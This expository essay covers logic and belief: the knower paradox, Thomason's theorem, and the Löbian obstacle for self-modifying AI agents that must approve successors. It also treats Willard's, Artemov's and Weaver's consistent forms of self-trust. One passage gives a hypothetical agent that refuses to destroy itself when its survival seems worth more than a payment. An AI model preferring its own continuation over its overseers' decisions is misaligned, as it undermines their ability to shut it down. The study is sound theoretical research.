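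Someone who treats belief as a predicate can use the same method. Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, builds a theory whose belief predicate applies to all sentences, including those that contain it. Beliefs are closed under inference, and every agent believes whatever the theory of belief proves. When he extends the theory to knowledge, he replaces the schema "if the agent knows φ, then φ" with the single axiom that everything known is true. His truth predicate does not satisfy True⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ for all φ, so the theory proves many instances of the old schema but not all, and it is consistent. He also uses a self-referential formula to define common knowledge from the knowledge of individuals, whereas operator logics need extra machinery to define it.

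Perlis has a second proof that uses neither a truth predicate nor any names. He adds an operator Sub(P, Q, A), which is equivalent to the result of replacing every occurrence of A in P except the last with Q. Now consider the formula

Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P).

Replacing the first two occurrences of P in ¬Sub(P, P, P) with ¬Sub(P, P, P) gives the negation of the whole formula. The formula is therefore equivalent to its own negation.

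This is a weaker argument against Thomason. The proof uses no principle about belief, so any logic with Sub would be inconsistent, even one without B. Sub is also a peculiar operator because it treats its arguments as text, so its result depends on their wording. Let A be "it is raining" and Q "it is cold". Sub turns "it is raining and it is raining" into "it is cold and it is raining". It leaves the equivalent "it is raining" unchanged, because the only occurrence of A is also the last.

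Grim describes systems in which some closed formulas serve as codes for other formulas, much as numerals do in arithmetic, and derives both the diagonal lemma and the knower paradox for operators in them. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* skips this construction and states the knower paradox in a propositional language with an operator by taking the troublesome sentence as an axiom. In *A new modal liar*, Parent (2016) argues that a similar paradox arises for necessity operators even without the rule of necessitation, and suggests that the advantages of operators "have been rather exaggerated".

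Self-reference can also arise without coding. Nicolai and Stern describe a view on which we generalise by quantifying directly into sentence position, rather than over names of sentences. Arthur Prior used quantifiers of this kind in *On a family of paradoxes* (1960). It follows from his reasoning that if Ann believes that nothing she believes is true, she must believe something else as well. Her belief cannot be true, since it would then be a true belief of hers. So it is false, which means that something she believes is true, and that must be a different belief. This isn't a contradiction, and an ideal believer has plenty of other beliefs, but it is strange that logic alone rules out a person with just that one belief.

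### Propositions as sets of worlds

If operators can have the problem and predicates can avoid it, something else must determine whether it arises. Schwarz (2013), in *Variations on a Montagovian theme*, argues that it depends on what kind of thing is believed. He thinks the formal limits on properties of sentences are more serious than philosophers often assume. We can avoid these limits by taking the objects of belief to be coarse-grained propositions, which are sets of possible worlds. He holds that avoiding them this way has little to do with the choice between operators and predicates.

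The two-world model shows how this can work. With two worlds there are only four sets of worlds, and so four propositions:

| Proposition | True in | Does Ann believe it? | "Ann does not believe it" is true in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library is open or shut | Worlds 1 and 2 | Yes | Neither world |
| The library is open | World 2 | Yes | Neither world |
| The library is shut | World 1 | No | Worlds 1 and 2 |
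| 0 = 1 | Neither world | No | Worlds 1 and 2 |

A proposition that played the role of λ would have the same entry in the second and fourth columns, and none of the four does. Yet we can treat belief as an ordinary predicate of these four propositions and quantify over them, as in "Ben believes every proposition that Ann believes". The diagonal lemma works for sentences because they have parts, which lets us replace a variable with a name, but a set of worlds has no variable to replace.

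So Thomason may be right to prefer propositions, but it matters which kind. If a proposition has parts arranged like the words of a sentence, we can give it a code and describe substitution in it, and the paradox may return. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, accordingly treats predicates of named propositions, like predicates of named sentences, as prone to Montague's paradox, though he argues that this is a poor reason to neglect the approach. Thomason's own *A model theory for propositional attitudes*, which also appeared in 1980, does not reduce propositions to sets of worlds. Its theory can distinguish logically equivalent beliefs, but it cannot rely on the table above.

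Schwarz's solution has serious drawbacks. All logical truths are true in every world, so they are the same proposition, and whoever believes one of them believes them all. An ideal believer does so anyway. But the truths of arithmetic are usually taken to hold in every world too, so anyone who believes that 0 = 0 also believes every other arithmetical truth, including that Peano arithmetic is consistent. That goes far beyond deductive closure, since no computer could list all these truths without also listing falsehoods. Contradictions also become a single proposition, true in no world. If Frege believed the conjunction of his inconsistent axioms, then on this view he believed that 0 = 1.

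Robert Stalnaker, who defends the view, replies that mathematical ignorance is ignorance about language. A student who doubts a theorem already believes the proposition that it expresses, but does not realise that this sentence expresses it. This is more plausible for an unfamiliar notation than for someone who understands every symbol and is looking for a proof. It also brings sentences back. To describe the student, we need the predicate

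E(x): the student believes that x expresses a truth.

E is a predicate of sentences, so Thomason's theorem applies to it. If the student satisfies Thomason's conditions with E in place of B, and E applies to Q, then E applies to every sentence. This argument requires only a language in which we can talk about what sentences express, whereas the one in Thomason's companion paper requires the content of a sentence to be computable.

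Ann's card raises the same problem. Suppose that in the two-world model the sentence on it, "Ann does not believe the sentence on this card", expresses some proposition P. Then P should be true in exactly the worlds where Ann does not believe P, but according to the table, there is no such proposition. Whittle (2017) describes the standard response to "the proposition expressed by this sentence is false", which is to deny that it expresses any proposition. If the sentence on Ann's card also expresses no proposition, she never believes it, because there is nothing to believe. Her argument then fails at its first step, when she supposes that she believes it.

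That solves the paradox for beliefs about the world and leaves all four conditions intact. But the sentence on the card is grammatical and uses familiar words, so we need a reason other than the paradox to think it expresses nothing. And if it expresses nothing, then Ann does not believe anything it expresses, which seems to be just what it was meant to express.

Thomason's theorem is therefore not a good argument against the view that sentences are what is believed. An agent can believe sentences and trust itself about all those that an operator logic could translate. Treating belief as an operator also leads to the same paradox once the language has a sufficiently strong truth predicate. The theorem does give some support to the view that sets of worlds are what is believed, because they lack the structure that self-reference requires. But a believer who speaks a language also has opinions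 about which of its sentences are true. If she accepts arithmetic and does not think every sentence true, those opinions must fail at least one of Thomason's conditions, whatever the objects of belief are.

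## Agents that must rely on their own conclusions

An agent that gives up believed soundness can still act on what it believes. If Ann believes the ice on a pond will hold her, she can walk across without any opinion about her own reliability. The conditional "if I believe the ice will hold, it will" adds nothing to her belief that it will hold.

She needs that conditional when she relies on a conclusion she has not reached yet. Suppose she is still at home and will judge the ice when she gets to the pond. To be sure now that the walk is safe, she has to think, "I will cross only if I conclude that the ice will hold, and if I conclude that, it will hold." The second half is believed soundness for a sentence she has no opinion about. If she sent a friend who judges ice exactly as she does, she would need the same belief about the friend.

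Ann will probably settle for the thought that she is usually right about ice. An agent that acts only on proofs can't do that.

### A successor with the same axioms

Suppose a machine controls the gates of a dam. It reasons in a consistent theory T, which includes Peano arithmetic and a description of the dam, and whose axioms a computer could list. The machine performs an act only after proving in T that the act is safe, meaning it will not lead to a flood.

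The machine is considering whether to build a faster successor and hand over the gates. The successor would have the same axioms and follow the same rule. Building it is itself an act, so the machine must first prove that none of the successor's acts will lead to a flood. (Assume that the dam is safe as long as nobody touches it.) Let Does(a) mean that the successor performs the act a, and let Prov stand for provability in T. The obvious proof is:

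1. For every act a, Does(a) → Prov⌜Safe(a)⌝. (the successor's rule)
2. For every act a, Prov⌜Safe(a)⌝ → Safe(a). (if T proves that an act is safe, it is safe)
3. For every act a, Does(a) → Safe(a). (from 1 and 2)

The machine can establish line 1 by inspecting the successor's program. Line 2 is believed soundness, with "T proves" in place of "I believe". If T proved line 2, it would prove Prov⌜Safe(a)⌝ → Safe(a) for each particular act, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that each act is safe, including opening every gate at once. So unless every possible act is provably safe, the machine cannot use this argument to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

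Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) and called it the Löbian obstacle. They say an agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors like itself, the way identical tiles cover a floor.

Even if the machine has proved that opening every gate at once would flood the town, it can't use line 1 to rule out that the successor will open them all. It would have to prove that T contains no proof that opening every gate is safe. That would also prove that T is consistent, which, by Gödel's second theorem, it can't do. Adding line 2 to the machine's axioms would be worse, because by Löb's theorem the machine would then prove that opening every gate is safe, and its rule would allow it to open them.

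A machine could have more ordinary reasons to hesitate. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted, much as people do. But in the dam example, the proof fails even though the successor has the same aim, axioms and rule as the machine that builds it.

The machine could avoid line 2 if it could predict everything the successor will do and prove each act safe, but then the successor would not be much use. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular acts. They call this requirement the Vingean principle. The article *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. People could tell from the way it searched through possible games that its moves would be aimed at winning, without knowing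 which moves it would make.

An earlier agent could consistently believe in its own consistency because its "I believe" was treated as a bare predicate. The dam's machine can't use this approach, because it knows the successor as a program and so has to reason about Prov.

The same problem arises for an agent that builds nothing, because its own later self will also act on conclusions it has not yet reached. One participant in the online discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* describes an agent offered ten dollars to destroy itself. The agent should refuse if it would do more than ten dollars' worth of good by continuing to exist. But if it can't show that its later decisions will be good, it has no proof that its survival is worth anything.

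### Why weaker successors run out

The machine can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let T₁ be T plus uniform reflection for T, which expresses T's soundness. Let T₂ be T₁ plus uniform reflection for T₁, and so on. Acts can be coded as numbers, so line 2 is an instance of uniform reflection for T. A machine that reasons in T₁ can therefore prove line 2 and approve a successor that reasons in T.

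A machine that starts with T₁₀ can build a successor that uses T₉, which can build one that uses T₈, and so on. The tenth successor uses T, and it can approve another successor in this way only if that successor gives up some of what T proves. Nate Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) compares this limited supply of steps to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that shortens as cells divide.

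An infinite supply of theories doesn't help. Suppose the first machine uses a theory that combines T₁, T₂, T₃ and all the later ones. It can approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any n, but it has to choose a particular n, and from there the supply is finite. Logicians continue such sequences past infinity using ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain of successors must end wherever the machine starts.

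The later machines can also prove less mathematics. Soares's example is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones. The player eventually wins with any strategy. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of each particular height, but not for all heights at once. Adding uniform reflection for Peano arithmetic makes the general statement provable. A successor without that axiom might be unable to prove that an act is safe if the proof depends on a fact of this kind.

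In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, someone who had read a draft pointed out that a theory can prove another consistent without being stronger than it. The logician Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in a theory that is neither stronger nor weaker. This might suggest that two machines with different axioms could take turns approving each other. But suppose that theories U and V both include Peano arithmetic and each proves the other consistent. Then we can reason inside U as follows:

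1. Suppose U is inconsistent. Some particular proof in U ends in 0 = 1, and V can check that proof. So V proves that U is inconsistent.
2. V also proves that U is consistent, so V is inconsistent.
3. But V is consistent. So U is consistent after all.

U therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. A similar argument rules out longer circles, so the sequence of successors can't return to an earlier theory.

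### Weaver's paradoxes of rational agency

An agent can also be unable to use a proof that exists. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes four puzzles of this kind, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each, a machine M reasons in a system S and may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. M seems to know enough to act, but its rule does not permit the action.

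| Paradox | What M can prove | What M needs |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust | Prov⌜A⌝, because an assistant has proved A | A |
| Reflective trust | Prov⌜A⌝, by a short argument that a very long proof exists | A |
| Reflectively coherent trust | For every n, Prov⌜A(n)⌝ | For every n, A(n) |
| Disjunctive trust | A or Prov⌜A⌝ | A |

In the first puzzle, M has built an assistant that proves theorems in S and alerts M when it has proved A. From the alert, M learns only that A is provable. M still has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows how the check will turn out. In the second puzzle, the proof of A may be too long for M to write out, even though M has a short proof that such a proof exists.

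Weaver points out that a programmer could handle both cases by changing the rule so that M may also act when it has proved that A is provable. This change gives M no new beliefs and only means that M's programmers are relying on S being sound.

The new rule does not help with reflectively coherent trust. M can sometimes prove every case of a general statement without being able to prove the statement itself, which is not strange on its own. For each n, M might be able to check that the first n digits of π contain no run of a hundred nines, even though there is no general reason why such a run never occurs. The puzzle arises when M also knows that it can prove every case. M would then like to conclude that the general statement is true, but it has proved "for every n, S proves A(n)", not "S proves that A(n) holds for every n".

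No consistent system can always allow this step. Let A(n) mean "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S proves each case, for the same reason that it proves each sentence "if n codes a proof of φ in S, then φ". That reasoning can be carried out in S, so S also proves that every case is provable. If S always allowed the step, it would therefore prove its own consistency.

The successor example has the same form if T can simulate the successor and the dam step by step. Let A(n) now mean "whatever the successor does at step n is safe". If the successor does nothing at step n, T can check that. If it acts, its rule ensures that T proves the act is safe. Either way T proves A(n). The machine knows this holds for every n, but it can't conclude that the successor is always safe. In the first two of Weaver's puzzles, M lacks only the time to read or write out a proof, whereas the dam's machine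 may be unable to prove what it needs in any amount of time.

In the last puzzle, M has proved that either A is true or A is provable. The new rule would let M act on either half, but M may not be able to prove either. Ignoring the words "it is provable that" wherever they occur would not solve this, because Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent". Without the words about proving, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it is inconsistent", which amounts to saying that it is inconsistent.

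### Whether agents need proof

Hardly any agents act only on proofs. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, asked anonymous reviewers to assess papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. One reviewer expected real agents to use logic where it helps, without basing all their reasoning on it. Another thought the problem would probably disappear for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from the kind of evidence people use.

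Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, largely agrees. He thinks that advanced AI will almost certainly not be based on logic, and he notes that people more or less manage to trust themselves. But he argues that if an agent's rules of thumb approximate an ideal that would not work, the rules probably won't work very well either, and that self-reference causes trouble outside logic too. His argument about rules of thumb assumes that they approximate proof, but someone who trusts a bridge because it has carried traffic for fifty years is not approximating a proof that it will stand.

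Paul Christiano takes the objection further in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He says that when an agent decides whether to build a successor, the successor's value is one more quantity to estimate. If the agent estimates such quantities as well as people do, it will not predictably overvalue or undervalue the successor. It does not need a general guarantee that the successor's conclusions are true, just as an employer does not need one before hiring somebody.

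In the 2013 discussion, defenders of the research replied that using probabilities weakens the proofs that self-trust is impossible, but does not by itself show that self-trust is possible. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to show that it is possible for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later self.

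Their simplest result is about an agent that starts by choosing a plan for every situation it might face. If the outcome depends only on what the agent does, and not on how it came to do it, then for any plan that involves self-modification, some plan without it does at least as well. But this agent makes only one decision, so it never has to rely on a later one.

An agent that decides each case as it arises can have good reason to modify itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button, then loses its memory of the choice and has to choose again. It knows the rules and is told which round it is in. It gets ten dollars for pressing green both times, five for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If in each round it expects to press red in the other, it will press red both times and get five dollars. It would do better to modify itself so that it always presses green.

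Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that if a plan is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its individual choices also looks at least as good to the agent. They show that the agent then has no reason to modify itself. Löb's theorem is no longer an obstacle, but they are not satisfied with this result. They say the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

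### Whether soundness is an empirical matter

Christiano points out that people trust themselves as far as experience has shown them to be trustworthy, without an axiom of self-trust. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgements like those of wise peers, as evidence that may be strong but that other evidence can outweigh.

He applies this to a sentence similar to λ, "I assign this sentence a probability below 50 percent." If he learns that he gives it 49 percent, he says, he will change his mind and believe it. That is a sensible response to what he has learned, but believing the sentence makes it false, so he can't keep that opinion either.

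*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent's belief in its own soundness belongs outside its logic. Whether a logic is sound depends on how its symbols relate to the world, and no proof can settle that. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason flawlessly and still draw false conclusions about a game. Every agent must therefore start by assuming that its logic is sound, then test that assumption against experience. According to the post, an agent that does so can accept a proof in its logic from any source, including a successor.

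A critic in the comments asks what the agent does with this extra belief. If the belief doesn't affect its decisions, the agent is in the same position as before. If it does, the agent is reasoning in a stronger logic, made up of the original logic and the claim that the original is sound. The agent can then trust another agent that uses only the original logic, but not one that also has the extra belief, so it can't trust an agent like itself.

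The author answers that it doesn't matter what else the successor believes, as long as it acts only on valid proofs in the original logic. That would be enough for a successor that just opens and shuts gates. But a successor that wants to build another one like itself will also need to rely on the soundness of the original logic, which it can't do if it may act only on proofs in that logic.

Experience can give the dam's machine good reason to trust T. If it has run for a century and no theorem of T has turned out to be false, it might reasonably add the axiom that T is sound. But then it reasons in T₁, as does any successor with the same axioms, and the century of evidence was about T. If the machine takes that evidence as a reason to trust T₁ as well, and adds the axiom that T₁ is sound, it reasons in T₂. It can avoid this by treating the evidence as making its conclusions probable, as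 Christiano recommends, instead of adding an axiom. He admits that it is unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what exactly it has then learned.

### Checking the program itself

Another suggestion is that the machine should check what the successor's program can do instead of relying on the successor's proofs. This sometimes works. Suppose T proves that opening two gates can never cause a flood, and the successor's controls make it impossible to open more than two. Then the successor is safe even if its reasoning is terrible. But it also can't open a third gate when that would be safe and useful. To let the successor decide when to open a third gate, the machine has to rely on the successor's judgement.

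Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes programs that can rewrite themselves, but only if each change comes with a proof that a small, trusted program can check. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change. In one example, she changes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, so that it multiplies when it reads a number followed by other numbers, and (2 3 4) gives 24. The proof shows that whatever worked before still works in the same way, so (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

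Supplying the proof with the change avoids the Löbian obstacle because nobody has to rely on an unseen conclusion. People do have to trust the checker, but the system doesn't have to prove that the checker is sound. Amin also lets the system change the standard for proposed changes, but only if a checkpoint one level up approves. She lists the theory of repeated reflection, the source of the sequence T₁, T₂, T₃, among the open questions.

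A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 post by Demski, asks whether research could similarly assume a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. An agent would then not have to approve a replacement for its most basic standards. The commenter still thinks the obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence.

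Christiano would rely more on testing. Earlier versions of a system can monitor later ones, and he thinks a fault that subtly changes a program's aims while leaving its behavior almost normal is much rarer than an ordinary bug. He also doesn't think a system needs billions of separate changes. Ten improvements of 30 percent each multiply its efficiency by more than 13, and by then it will be much better at designing the next version. The case for testing depends heavily on the number of changes. If each change had an independent 1 percent chance of going badly wrong, ten changes would all succeed about 90 percent of the time, but a thousand almost never would.

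If ten changes are enough, the machine can start with T₁₀. One of the reviewers similarly suggested that an agent could start with enough reflection axioms for any finite number of generations. Soares replies that this helps in a sense but misses the point, because MIRI was studying the obstacle as a symptom of something missing from existing theories of good reasoning, and was not planning to build agents that reason in arithmetic. He says MIRI also tried another of the reviewer's suggestions, building agents from separately replaceable parts, and quickly found that it did not help.

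Soares's reply is a reason to study the problem, but it does not show that anyone who builds a machine will run into it. Ten axioms could cover ten planned redesigns. They would soon run out if the agent used one each time it had to prove that its own later decisions would be good, because an agent that makes plans constantly relies on its later decisions.

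## Weaker forms of self-trust that are consistent

An agent that has to rely on its own conclusions could trust itself in a weaker sense than believing that it is sound. One agent described earlier believed in its own consistency and remained consistent, but only because it never connected its word "believe" with the rules that produced its beliefs. Most of the constructions below concern agents that can describe their own reasoning, as the machine at the dam can, and that have to give up something else.

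### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

From 1993 onwards, the computer scientist Dan Willard studied theories that have their own consistency as an axiom. Such a theory consists of a base theory A plus the sentence "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from A together with this sentence." Willard (2013) explains in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* that this sentence is easy to write in arithmetic, but adding it usually makes the theory inconsistent. If A includes Peano arithmetic, for example, the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Willard looked for theories weak enough to remain consistent when the sentence is added.

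His main systems have a symbol for addition but none for multiplication. They express "x times y is z" as "z ÷ x is y, and (z − 1) ÷ x is less than y", dropping any remainder when dividing. For example, 3 times 4 is 12 because 12 ÷ 3 is 4 and 11 ÷ 3 is only 3. The systems can prove that if x times y is z, then y times x is z. They can also prove that 3 and 4 have a product, but not that every pair of numbers has one.

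Call a sentence *universal* if it says that all numbers have some property that we can check for each number by a finite search. Given a theory A, Willard's system has four groups of axioms:

1. Axioms for 0, 1, addition and doubling, which allow it to name every number.
2. A finite list of axioms that prove every true sentence a finite search can check.
3. For each universal sentence φ, "if A proves φ, then φ".
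4. "No universal sentence and its negation are both provable from these axioms, including this one."

Willard proved that this system is consistent if the axioms of A are true. The third group of axioms is local reflection for A, limited to universal sentences. If A is Peano arithmetic, the system therefore proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic itself cannot prove. The system also has its own consistency as an axiom.

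The system's escape from Gödel's theorem depends on what its fourth axiom counts as a proof. A common explanation is that the diagonal lemma fails without multiplication, but that can't be right as it stands, because the fourth axiom refers to itself and Willard uses a version of the diagonal lemma to construct it.

The axiom is about *semantic tableaux*. To prove φ, we start from ¬φ and break it into simpler sentences, branching wherever there are alternatives, until every branch contains some sentence and its negation. Tableaux do not use modus ponens, which infers ψ from φ and φ → ψ. They prove the same theorems as ordinary proofs, but a tableau may be far longer. We cannot simply join a tableau for φ → ψ to one for φ to get a tableau for ψ, so the usual argument that provability is closed under deduction fails. Löb's proof requires the agent to believe that provability is closed in this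 way.

Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers quickly. Doubling 2 ten times gives a number with 12 binary digits, while squaring it ten times gives one with 1,025. A theory that can multiply any two numbers can therefore use short proofs to reach the codes of very long proofs, which is roughly how Gödel's argument still applies even for tableaux.

There is little room to strengthen these systems. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, credits Robert Solovay, building on work by Pavel Pudlák and others, with showing that a theory cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs, which use modus ponens, if it proves the usual laws of arithmetic and that every number has a successor. This holds even if the theory can't prove that every two numbers have a sum. Some theories that don't prove that every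 number has a successor can prove their own consistency for such proofs.

*How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard 2020) shows that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies again if we let a tableau use every sentence of the form "φ or not φ" as an axiom. Tableaux already prove these sentences, and adding them as axioms proves nothing new. But a tableau can now split into a branch with φ and a branch with ¬φ. Closing the second branch amounts to proving φ, which the first branch can then use, so the tableau effectively has modus ponens.

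An agent of this kind gives up Robinson arithmetic, in which any two numbers have a product. It can say that tableau proofs from its own axioms will never produce a contradiction, but it cannot say this about ordinary proofs, even though both methods prove the same theorems. It assumes its own consistency without evidence. Willard calls this an "instinctive faith" and accepts that it is less than a proof.

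### Consistency under another description

Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency if we describe its proofs in an unusual way, as Feferman showed in 1960. In one version, we order the axioms by length and call a proof *cautious* if the axioms up to the longest one it uses are consistent. No cautious proof can end in 0 = 1, because such a proof would show that its axioms were inconsistent. We can formalize this argument in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves that no cautious proof ends in 0 = 1. Since Peano arithmetic is in fact consistent, all its proofs are cautious, so the sentences with cautious proofs are exactly its theorems.

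This predicate meets two of the three provability conditions. Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of any finite collection of its own axioms, so whenever it proves φ, it also proves that φ has a cautious proof. It also proves closure, because it can prove that joining two cautious proofs gives another cautious proof. By Löb's theorem, it therefore cannot prove the third condition, belief in its own introspection. Feferman's predicate is an arithmetical analogue of the earlier agent that believed it was closed and consistent but did not believe it was introspective.

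Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, objects that this trivialises the question. We could treat Frege's inconsistent theory in the same way and count only its cautious proofs, and the result would be consistent, but we would not think better of Frege's axioms. We want to know whether a theory would be consistent without the precaution, and the new description does not help settle that within Peano arithmetic. Whittle also thinks that using such predicates changes the subject, since having a cautious proof is a different property from having a proof, even if the same sentences have both.

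He prefers to add a new predicate Pr, meant to express provability in the enlarged theory itself, with two rules:

- From φ, infer Pr⌜φ⌝.
- From ¬φ, infer ¬Pr⌜φ⌝.

The theory refutes 0 = 1, so it proves ¬Pr⌜0 = 1⌝ in one step. Whittle shows that if the original theory is true, so is the enlarged one, with Pr read as intended. The enlarged theory proves that a sentence is unprovable exactly when it refutes that sentence. An agent that reasoned in this way could say "I don't believe that 0 = 1" but never "I have no view on whether it is raining in Lima." The enlarged theory also can't prove the general claim that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, though Whittle has a more elaborate theory that can.

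### Proving consistency one case at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov thinks that Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency in the ordinary sense, and that Gödel's theorem concerns a different claim. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2024) discusses an example from Moshe Vardi. The example starts with Peano arithmetic, adds an axiom that it is consistent, adds another that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on, then combines all these theories into one. Any derivation in the combined theory uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to one of the stages. The combined theory has an axiom stating that this stage is consistent, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1.

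Artemov accepts this argument as a proof that the combined theory is consistent, using only its own axioms. It gives a method for proving each of the infinitely many sentences "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on, but it does not prove the single sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". He calls such an argument a *selector proof*, which consists of a mechanical procedure that produces a proof of each case, together with a single proof that the procedure always works.

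For Peano arithmetic, the procedure takes a derivation and finds the maximum complexity of its sentences. Tarski showed that no arithmetical formula defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic, but for any given complexity, some formula defines truth for the sentences up to that complexity. The procedure uses the formula for the derivation's maximum complexity to prove that each line is true and that 0 = 1 is not. Peano arithmetic can prove that this always works, so it proves that for every n, it can prove that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

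In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that this is the consistency Hilbert cared about, because Hilbert was concerned with actual, finite derivations. The single sentence is stronger because some structures that satisfy Peano arithmetic contain extra, infinite "numbers", and in some of these structures an infinite number passes the formal test for being a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov also notes that mathematicians already rely on selector proofs. For example, we say that arithmetic proves the principle of complete induction, although it proves a separate sentence for each formula.

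Few people dispute the mathematics, but several have questioned whether it amounts to a proof of consistency. In 2019, the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out that even a weak fragment of Peano arithmetic can prove that, for every n, any theory containing Q proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in that theory. This holds even for Peano arithmetic with 0 = 1 added as an axiom, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, while a consistent one can check that n does not code such a proof. Artemov replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) that Heck had misunderstood his proposal and was criticising a notion that Artemov himself had rejected.

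Requiring an explicit procedure does not remove the problem. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner 2026) extends Artemov's method to set theory and also describes a procedure that works for the wrong reason. Given n, the procedure checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n does not, it writes the check out as a proof. If n does, it uses the contradiction to derive that n does *not* code a proof of 0 = 1. The theory can prove that this procedure always delivers the required proof.

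Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, gives the general reason. When a machine can check each case, a theory T has a selector proof of all the cases exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, all the cases hold". If the cases together express T's own consistency, this condition becomes "if T is consistent, T is consistent", which is trivial. The same result explains why Peano arithmetic has no selector proof that it stays consistent when we add its consistency as an axiom. Peano arithmetic would have to prove "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is the enlarged theory", and the enlarged theory would then prove its own consistency.

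Artemov excludes Grobner's kind of procedure because it does not come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency. He admits that this takes informal judgement, but rightly says that his critics also need judgement to decide which formula properly expresses consistency. But any other claim about all numbers, such as Fermat's last theorem, can also be interpreted in structures with infinite numbers, and we don't usually replace such a claim with a list of its cases. Artemov needs a reason to treat consistency differently, and the finiteness of derivations doesn't provide one, because the numbers in Fermat's theorem are finite too.

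Artemov also says that his result removes a perceived barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. The result may help a system check derivations it already has. But the machine at the dam needed to rely on proofs it had not seen. To do that, it has to move from knowing that it can prove each case to concluding that every case is true, and Artemov stresses that selector proofs do not allow this step.

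### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver does allow an agent to make a general statement about all its theorems, but it says less about them than that they are true. He takes a theory of arithmetic S and adds a predicate for being *assertible*, which means having a perfect rational justification. Write □⌜φ⌝ for "φ is assertible". His principles include:

- □⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (□⌜φ⌝ → □⌜ψ⌝)
- If □⌜φ(n)⌝ for every n, then □⌜for every n, φ(n)⌝.
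- φ → □⌜φ⌝ (*capture*)

Capture resembles the conditional φ → B⌜φ⌝, which would make Ann believe every truth about a stranger's pocket. Weaver avoids this by using intuitionistic logic, in which "if φ, then ψ" means that we can turn any proof of φ into a proof of ψ. We can recognise a proof when we have one, so a proof of φ gives us a proof that φ is assertible. Intuitionistic logic does not assume "φ or not φ", and Weaver does not add it for sentences containing □.

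The enlarged theory, S□, also has an axiom that its other axioms are assertible. By capture, this axiom is assertible as well. Rules of inference lead from assertible sentences to assertible sentences, so S□ can go through any proof line by line and establish that

every sentence S□ proves is assertible.

S□ can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. As in Artemov's argument, S□ proves that it can prove each sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and by the second principle the general statement is too.

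S□ cannot go on to conclude that it is consistent, because it lacks the principle □⌜φ⌝ → φ, which Weaver calls *release*. To see why, take a sentence λ equivalent to ¬□⌜λ⌝.

1. Suppose λ. Then λ is not assertible. But by capture it is assertible, which is a contradiction. So ¬λ.
2. By capture, □⌜¬λ⌝.
3. By release, if λ were assertible, it would be true. Since ¬λ, it is not assertible.
4. That is what λ says, so λ, which contradicts line 1.

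Without release, the argument stops at line 2. In classical logic, we could infer □⌜λ⌝ from ¬λ, and 0 = 1 would then be assertible. Intuitionistic logic does not allow that inference.

Making release assertible without accepting it outright would not help. From □⌜□⌜λ⌝ → λ⌝ and □⌜¬λ⌝ we get □⌜¬□⌜λ⌝⌝, hence □⌜λ⌝, and finally □⌜0 = 1⌝. This is Thomason's theorem for assertibility. Weaver himself rejects release because accepting it means endorsing all proofs at once, including those that use release, which is circular.

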